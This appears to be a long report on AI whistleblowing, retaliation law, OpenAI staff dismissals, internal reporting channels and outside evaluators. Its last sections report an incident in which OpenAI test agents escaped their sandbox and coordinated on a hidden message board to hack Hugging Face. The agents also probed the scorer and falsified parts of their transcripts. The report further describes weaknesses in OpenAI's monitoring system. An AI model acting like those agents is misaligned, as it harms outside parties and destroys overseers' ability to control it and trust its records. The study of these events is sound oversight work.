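The companies didn't dispute these descriptions in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a good argument against trying to solve the problem by never selling the strongest models. Anthropic's own staff would still use such a model, but customers and independent researchers couldn't discover its faults. Overseers would then depend even more on what employees told them.

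### The "Right to Warn" argument

Thirteen current and former staff made a general case for letting employees speak in June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI carries serious risks, possibly including human extinction, as the companies themselves acknowledge.
2. AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and specially designed company structures aren't enough to overcome them.
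3. The companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and dangers that outsiders don't. They have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and some won't volunteer it.
4. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company.
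6. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't solve this, because they focus on illegal acts and many of the risks are legal.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. That fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation.

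The premise about company structures is well supported, since OpenAI's nonprofit board had lost its fight with Altman seven months earlier. The premise about confidentiality is harder to judge. OpenAI's exit release let people report to government agencies, but the whistleblowers who went to the SEC that summer also complained about its other agreements, which may have been stricter. Even where staff can report freely, an agency can do little about a danger that no rule prohibits.

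The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

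The request about publishing confidential information is the most controversial. A manager could object that it would destroy trust inside the company. If anybody in a meeting might later publish what was said, executives will hold smaller meetings, and they may well leave out the safety researchers first. The signatories answer that staff should use an anonymous internal process first, once an adequate one exists. A company can therefore make public disclosure rarer by building a good process.

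Nobody is assigned to decide whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose a researcher tells the board that a model is dangerous, and the board listens carefully and disagrees. She may think the process failed, while the directors think it worked. A company could also call a useless hotline adequate. Letting the independent organisation decide would be a sensible fix, provided that the company doesn't choose or pay it.

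Leaks are another worry. The signatories accept that staff should protect trade secrets and not reveal confidential information unnecessarily. Someone can follow that rule and still disclose that a test never happened. The rule doesn't help much when the danger lies in the secret itself, for example a cheaper training method that also makes a model's reasoning unreadable. An expert at the independent organisation could examine such a method without publishing it, which is probably the best argument for having such an organisation.

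The hardest objection to answer is that people who leave choose which evidence to present. They describe the request for chips that managers refused but not the ones they granted, and staff who leave contented seldom write about it. The company has the complete records and can publish them in reply, but doing so may reveal secrets or private messages.

This bias can also favor the companies. Two days before Leike's departure, his co-leader Sutskever announced his own and predicted that OpenAI's artificial general intelligence would be "both safe and beneficial". Half a year earlier, in a memo to the directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Someone who read only his farewell post would not have known about that accusation. Friendly resignation statements deserve about as much suspicion as hostile ones, and checking either kind requires getting the records.

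### What the statements changed

Public statements clearly affected what lawmakers asked in 2024, though the results were small. According to The Decoder, the five senators wrote to OpenAI in response to press reports that came partly from former employees. Their letter, from Senator Schatz's office, cites a Vox article about the safety resignations. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what share it was spending. OpenAI then publicly restated the commitment. Grassley cited the Right to Warn letter in his own letter to Altman about secrecy agreements.

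Coxon's thread got far more attention. CNA reports that it drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from staff, including from lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) opens its case for legislation with his resignation.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes much further and credits the thread with bringing three senators together on one bill, which Cruz was working on with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But work on the bill began before the thread. In late July, more than a month before Coxon resigned, Thune told Reuters he had already spent "quite a while" on it. The thread may have made the senators hurry, or made it easier for them to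 talk about the bill in public.

Other proposals also predate Coxon's thread. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists two House bills from July, one for audits of AI developers and one requiring a way to shut down advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September. A bill on AI agents came the day after the thread, but its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, which had worried Congress since the summer.

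Attention didn't quickly lead to legislation either. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on 15 September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Two weeks later, talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and both said no committee would act before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

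Senator Brian Schatz was still complaining about delay when the Axios report came out on 24 November. He called waiting until the next year "absolutely indefensible", IBTimes UK reports. Casar wanted the public to "hear directly from these employees". At a hearing, members of Congress could ask the employees which model had hidden its reasoning, in which test, and who had seen the results.

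## Telling retaliation from discipline for leaking

If an employee loses her job soon after telling Congress what she saw in a safety test, her employer will almost never give her testimony as the reason. It is more likely to say that she mishandled confidential information, and sometimes that will be true. OpenAI has faced suspicions of retaliation over several people it dismissed between April 2024 and October 2026.

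### How a court would decide

Retaliation is dismissing or otherwise harming someone because of a disclosure. The cause is hard to establish when a company has several reasons at once. An engineer might report a skipped safety test and break a confidentiality rule in the same month, and her manager might be angry about both.

Many US whistleblower statutes use a two-stage test to tell retaliation from discipline. The employee must first show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even a small one. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. This is a higher standard, which judges often explain as "highly probable".

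An employee who claims retaliation doesn't have to prove ill will. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under a law that protects people who report fraud, the US Supreme Court held that a bank's former employee did not need to prove "retaliatory intent".

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator in March that her company skipped half its safety tests. Her manager finds out in April. In May the company dismisses her for emailing a test report to her personal account, which its rules forbid. She admits sending the email, but she also has a message in which her manager wrote, "First the regulator, and now this." That is probably enough to show that her disclosure to the regulator contributed to her dismissal.

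The company now has to show that it would have dismissed her for the email alone. Six of her colleagues have sent documents home in the past two years. The company will probably win if it dismissed all six, but it will probably lose if it warned five and dismissed only the one who had sent hundreds of files to a competitor.

The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the jurors think there is a 90% chance that the engineer's report played some part in her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She passes the first stage because 90% is more than half. Courts put no number on "clear and convincing", but if we set it at 75% for illustration, the company's 60% is too low to pass the second stage, so she wins.

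Under a rule that made her prove the report was the main motive, the same jurors would probably decide against her. They think it more likely than not that the company would have fired her for the email alone, so they are unlikely to be confident that the report was the main reason. When the evidence is incomplete, she loses under this rule, whereas the company loses under the two-stage test. Because the company holds nearly all the records, the two-stage test gives it a reason to produce them.

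### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed The Information's report that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation. Both men had worked on the Superalignment team, though Izmailov had moved to research on reasoning. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking.

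Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He said that people at OpenAI often asked for outside comments this way, and that the company had objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

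He thought OpenAI had another reason for dismissing him. He had written a memo warning that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and had sent it to some directors after a security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this. By his account, the company later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI has given a much shorter public account, telling The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi summarised the podcast interview and cautioned that it was only one side of the story, but added that OpenAI had not responded in more than a week.

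If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is correct, OpenAI would have great difficulty at the second stage of the test, because an employer that says the leak alone would have led to a warning can't easily show that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone. But his word is the only public evidence of the conversation. A note made by the other participant could confirm or refute his account.

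Aschenbrenner also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, but this is weaker evidence. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that 95% of staff signed, which would leave about 40 who didn't, and nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed them at an unusual rate. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo apparently didn't sign either, and both resigned.

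Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account, so we have little to compare with the reported accusation. Even if OpenAI retaliated against Aschenbrenner, we would still not know why it dismissed Izmailov.

### The executive who opposed a product

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. She worried about its effect on users and whether OpenAI could keep it away from children.

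OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She says the accusation is false.

To assess her case, an investigator would want to know when the colleague complained, whether anyone who wanted the product encouraged him to, and what OpenAI did about similar complaints against executives who did not oppose its plans. Whether she revealed a secret does not decide the case. The company has a good reason not to publish any of this information, because the colleague is entitled to privacy too. If his complaint was sincere, the law also protects him from punishment for making it.

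It also isn't clear that she made a disclosure, since she seems to have argued her case within management. If OpenAI dismissed her for that, it punished dissent, which could be just as bad for safety but might be harder to challenge in court. The public evidence doesn't favour either side.

### Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang

Much more is known about the dismissals of 1 October 2026. A month earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked the model's internal design and began looking for the source.

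According to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. The security staff saw that some of the three had set their messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

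Korbak and Balesni both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed the plan with a director and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

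Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Over the summer she had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

| Researcher | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason |
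| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property | He broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

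All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and that they received no written explanation. Greenblatt specifically denies giving any to The Information. METR has since hired him.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee according to The Indian Express (2026). They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the wider field. They denied being the source for The Information. Dent reports that they wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

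OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns". They said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, and they agreed with the three that being able to monitor models is important. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a "pattern of misconduct", and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

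OpenAI is therefore claiming to know something worse than anything the three have described. That is possible, because the three can answer only the accusations they have heard, and a guilty employee would also say the company had been vague.

### What the known facts suggest

If Korbak accurately reports what OpenAI told him, the company's stated reason was his contact with outside evaluators, so the two sides partly agree about the cause. They disagree about whether he had permission to communicate with the evaluators as he did. A court might then spend less time on motive than on the company's rules and on whether the law protects messages to an evaluator the company had invited in.

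How suspicious the disappearing messages are depends on how many innocent people use them. Suppose OpenAI initially thought there was a 10% chance that a particular researcher was leaking, and that 95% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 80% of innocent safety researchers also use them, finding such messages raises the chance only to about 12%. If only 10% do, it rises to about 51%. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which suggests that the 80% figure is closer to the truth.

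A company can object to disappearing messages even if it doesn't suspect a leak. The chats partly concerned the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general has since issued subpoenas about it. An employer has good reason to want records of such work kept on its own systems. If that was OpenAI's complaint, it could have said so without revealing any secret.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email, but its spokeswoman later said the access was not a problem. Courts treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext, a stated reason that hides the true one. However, the spokeswoman may have meant that OpenAI objected only to what Wang opened with that access.

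The timing also does little to show whether the dismissals were retaliation or discipline. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, point out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord on outside evaluation. But security staff had examined the phones about a week before the dismissals, so the investigation was well under way before he signed. The researchers' safety work and the leak to The Information both reached a critical point in August and September, so a dismissal soon afterwards fits either explanation.

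Balesni himself has allowed for an innocent explanation, writing after the Journal's article that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Such an investigation would be unfair to him, but it would not be retaliation unless his contacts with outsiders were protected disclosures.

### Developments since the letter

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply, and a letter, unlike a subpoena,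 can't compel one.

The same letter mentions two employees who warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. If those two are still in their jobs and doing well, that would support OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, at least when the criticism stays inside the company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In the introduction to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, but he does not mention the dismissals. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*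 (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

The state's lawyers may eventually obtain internal messages about the Hugging Face investigation, which Korbak and Balesni worked on. Those messages might show what contact OpenAI had approved with Greenblatt. The three researchers do not seem to have sued, though their own lawsuit would be a much more direct way to get the records.

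The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. This has not happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. However, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that all three researchers consider the terms a retreat from the "employee-like access" that Altman had endorsed.

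### Whether other staff have gone quiet

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment keeps people from saying things they are allowed to say. It can happen without retaliation. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss the three, colleagues who don't know those reasons may decide that talking to an evaluator is dangerous.

The direct evidence comes mainly from the three themselves. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now, and are afraid of raising safety concerns". Wang fears that staff will not tell the new evaluators "what's really going on". Both are reporting or predicting other people's feelings, and both have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. But frightened employees are unlikely to confirm this publicly, so the lack of named witnesses is only weak evidence against it.

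OpenAI staff were still talking to reporters nearly eight weeks after the dismissals, when Axios published its report on unreleased models. But people who will talk to a reporter only anonymously may already have stopped talking to evaluators under their own names.

A before-and-after count would be better. OpenAI and METR could compare how many staff raised problems with METR in August and in November, allowing for the end of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could also publish how many concerns reached its internal channels in each month. It would have a strong reply to Wang if the numbers held steady.

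OpenAI could reduce the fear without settling who was right about the dismissals. Korbak has asked AI companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI could publish a page listing which apps are approved, who can give permission and which subjects are off limits, without revealing anything about the three people dismissed.

### The case for strict rules

OpenAI has reason to worry about spies among its staff. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI company. No court has yet ruled on whether he is guilty.

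NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that staff had complained about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT. Anyone who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some who complained to OpenAI's leaders and directors concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on it.

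These reports support strict rules about model designs, because OpenAI could not take back a leaked design, whatever the leaker's motives. Anthropic withholds its designs even from METR, so a company can keep designs secret without being hostile to outside evaluation. An employer that waited for proof beyond doubt before acting on a suspected leak would lose a lot of secrets.

Staff who complained about weak security were also raising a safety concern. Aschenbrenner says his memo to the directors complained of weak security, so dismissing him over it would have made OpenAI less secure. Restricting who can see a design protects it better than inspecting phones after it has leaked, and would also leave fewer innocent people under suspicion when something did leak.

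In September 2026 the Senate received a bill on insider threats at AI suppliers. An insider threat is a risk from someone who already has access, such as an employee working for a foreign government. Monitoring systems usually detect such people by flagging unusual behaviour, such as an engineer copying files she doesn't need for her daily work. A whistleblower collecting evidence of a skipped test would do the same. Any law that encourages suppliers to watch their staff more closely therefore needs an exception for reports to regulators and Congress, and a rule that stops managers from seeing what the monitoring finds about reports that concern them.

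### What would settle the cases

Outsiders can rarely tell whether these dismissals were retaliation or discipline, because the company holds the investigation file, the policies and the messages between the people who made the decision. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Publishing the file might expose colleagues who gave evidence, or show future leakers how the company traces leaks.

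Legal caution is a likelier explanation than privacy for why the three researchers themselves have no written reasons for their firing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to him and predicted that it wouldn't, "because our firing was pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A private letter to him would have exposed nobody, but it would have committed the company to one account if he sued.

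Vague rules make retaliation harder to tell from discipline. "Sensitive information" could mean the design of Astra or a remark that a safety test is behind schedule. If a rule covers both, nearly everyone who works with outsiders has probably broken it at some point, and the company can choose whom to punish. Even if the person it punishes did break the rule, the punishment could still be retaliation.

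That is why the treatment of other employees would be the most useful evidence. The Journal reported that the security team questioned people besides the three. An investigator could find out who else had used Signal to message outsiders, what they had shared, and whether they kept their jobs.

| Record | Would point to retaliation | Would point to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Files on others questioned about the leak | People who did the same things but had not pressed for outside scrutiny kept their jobs | OpenAI dismissed everyone who had done the same things |
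| OpenAI's rules and permissions from the summer of 2026 | An executive had approved the contacts with Greenblatt | A clear written rule forbade them |
| The material the researchers shared | Nothing in it was secret | It described Astra's design |
| Messages between the people who decided | They complained about the researchers' safety campaigning | They discussed only the leak and the policies |
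| The start of the investigation | Someone named the three before there was any evidence against them | Access logs led to them |

Some of the Signal messages are presumably gone, but the rest of these records should still exist. OpenAI could give them to a retired judge whom both sides accept instead of publishing them. The judge would read the file in confidence and announce only whether the company would still have dismissed each of the three if they had not been in contact with outside safety groups.

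## Internal reporting channels and outside evaluators

A retired judge could read OpenAI's files only after three people had lost their jobs. An employee who finds a problem needs to tell someone while there is still time to fix it, and that person must be able to act even against senior managers' wishes. An internal reporting channel can provide such a person, and outside evaluators may notice problems that nobody has reported.

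### What a reporting channel needs

Most complaints don't need an elaborate reporting channel. If a test server keeps failing, a manager will usually be glad to hear about it. But a complaint about somebody powerful needs a much stronger channel.

Employees must be able to report and receive replies anonymously, because investigators nearly always have questions. An outside firm can run a numbered mailbox for this.

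An internal report must go to someone who does not work for the person it is about. Nearly everyone in a company works for the chief executive, so a report about the chief executive must go to someone whom only the board can hire or dismiss.

The recipient also needs to have a duty to investigate a report and answer it by a fixed date. Otherwise the easiest response to an awkward report is to leave it unanswered, and the employee can't tell whether anyone is investigating. The Right to Warn letter left open how to tell when an internal process has failed, and a missed deadline would be a clear sign.

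Finally, for each report, the directors must see a record that managers can't edit. They learn very little from a yearly total, because a company can count a report as "resolved" without investigating it.

### One report, two channels

Suppose an engineer called Maya notices that the software monitoring a model was off for nine days during a training run. The head of research has since signed a statement that it was on throughout.

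Maya's company has a "speak up" form on its internal website, which records her name because she has to log in to use it. The form goes to a compliance manager, who works for the general counsel, who works for the chief executive. The compliance manager knows nothing about training runs, so he asks the head of research whether the complaint has merit. The head of research says that engineers switched the monitor off for maintenance and nothing went wrong. The manager closes the case, and nobody writes to Maya. In December the directors see a slide that lists 41 concerns received that year, all marked as resolved.

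The compliance manager asked the person who knew the most about the run, who also had the most to lose. None of this requires anyone to have acted in bad faith.

In a better system, Maya submits a report through an outside firm's website and gets a case number. The report goes to the head of internal audit, and an entry appears the same day in a log that the outside directors can read. He has 45 days to reach a finding. He uses the website to ask Maya which run she means. Only four engineers worked on that run, so he requests the monitoring records for twenty runs to avoid exposing her.

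The auditor finds the gap in the records and then interviews the head of research, who says he relied on a colleague's word. The auditor tells the directors that the signed statement was false, that he can't show the head of research knew this, and that nobody has checked what the model did during the nine days. The directors order that check, and Maya gets a short answer.

The directors might instead conclude that the gap was harmless. Maya would still have an answer with a date on it, and could decide whether to go to a regulator.

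The full process takes far more work than the form, but the company only needs it for serious complaints. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and the people they accuse deserve a chance to reply.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in late 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit papers. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the framework, who was to update the board regularly on serious breaches. Reports about that officer could go to directors. This process would give Maya much of what she needs, but only if the gap in monitoring violated the framework. A report about the chief executive would also go first to one of his colleagues.

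In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover audit, board oversight and risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up.

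Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was largest in governance, at 75% compared with 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because good governance practices already exist in other industries, whereas some of the science of measuring AI risk does not.

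Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a dedicated risk executive. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a similar role, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not.

These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they do. A company with a useless hotline would score well if its framework described the hotline well, and an excellent hotline wouldn't count if the framework left it out.

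### Internal auditors and compliance reviews

The internal audit team that Schuett proposes would be a suitable recipient for Maya's report, because it answers to the directors. He uses "internal audit" in its strict corporate sense, so a company's testing of its own model does not by itself count as one.

Schuett warns that internal audit risks capture by managers and also adds friction. The friction seems a minor drawback, because an effective check will probably slow some work down. Skilled auditors may be harder to find at an AI company, since someone who can tell from training records that a monitor was off could probably earn more as a researcher.

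Most listed companies already use a risk management model that includes internal audit, so the practice may spread as AI companies go public. But a newly listed company's internal auditors are likely to start with its accounts.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is a separate question from whether the framework is any good. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews.

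Homewood and colleagues set out several versions of an outside review. In the smallest, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and published policies, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the fullest, accountants and technical experts together interview staff and examine internal systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. The smallest version would have done almost nothing for OpenAI's old board, because reviewers can't tell from an organisation chart whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved a model.

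Homewood and colleagues say that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also warn that staff may censor themselves, that a wrong result could give false comfort, and that reviewers might leak secrets. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and keeping documents in a guarded room.

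A vague framework is a bigger obstacle to a compliance review. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, a reviewer will struggle to show that it broke the promise.

A framework can also leave some models out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released, but it covers internally used models only in some cases. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

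### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's investigation of the attack is one of the most detailed public examples of outsiders examining an AI company's failure from inside its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack and the terms on which OpenAI let the investigators in.

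The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

They saw more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a hidden message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers.

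The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI to select their evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. In their second draft, the investigators pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. If the investigation had ended after the first two visits, they would have read less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually read.

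METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own account the same day, which METR had not seen in advance. The two accounts differ in a couple of ways.

OpenAI and METR differ first on why the agents attacked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR thought they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis.

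METR also found that agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts. This matters because transcripts are among the main records that a company or an evaluator uses to learn what an agent did. OpenAI's post lists four patterns of bad behaviour behind the incident but doesn't include concealment. The omission may not mean much, because the post summarises a longer technical report.

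### What METR could not examine

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the design of the test. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

In its post, OpenAI addresses one of the excluded subjects. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The attack on Hugging Face began less than a week later.

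This looks like a failure of internal reporting, and METR was not allowed to investigate it. The admission is believable because it embarrasses OpenAI. But OpenAI does not explain who knew in May, whether they tried to warn anyone, or how far any warning got. An investigator with a wider brief could have asked about this and looked for a connection with the two employees' warnings about monitoring that House Democrats mention in their letter.

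Many transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice its analysis agents lying, but it could not rule that out, and it did catch them making mistakes. The main facts, such as the existence of the board and the attack, don't depend on the agents' judgement, but METR's account of what motivated the attack depends on it much more.

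OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR protected itself by stating on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn how much the removed material matters even though they can't see it.

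A second exercise that summer gave METR weaker rights. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The researchers found several, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

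### From the September pledges to the November agreements

Companies had used outside testers for years, often just before releasing a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and two government institutes among the groups that had helped it check for serious risks. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can study how the company trains and monitors its models.

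In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Koch and his co-authors describe one of its four commitments as partnering with an independent external auditor or evaluator. This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by giving a small task to an evaluator of its choice.

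In a 9 October statement defending the dismissal of METR's contact Tomek Korbak and two colleagues, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express. It announced four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold material and choose which staff the team meets |
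| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

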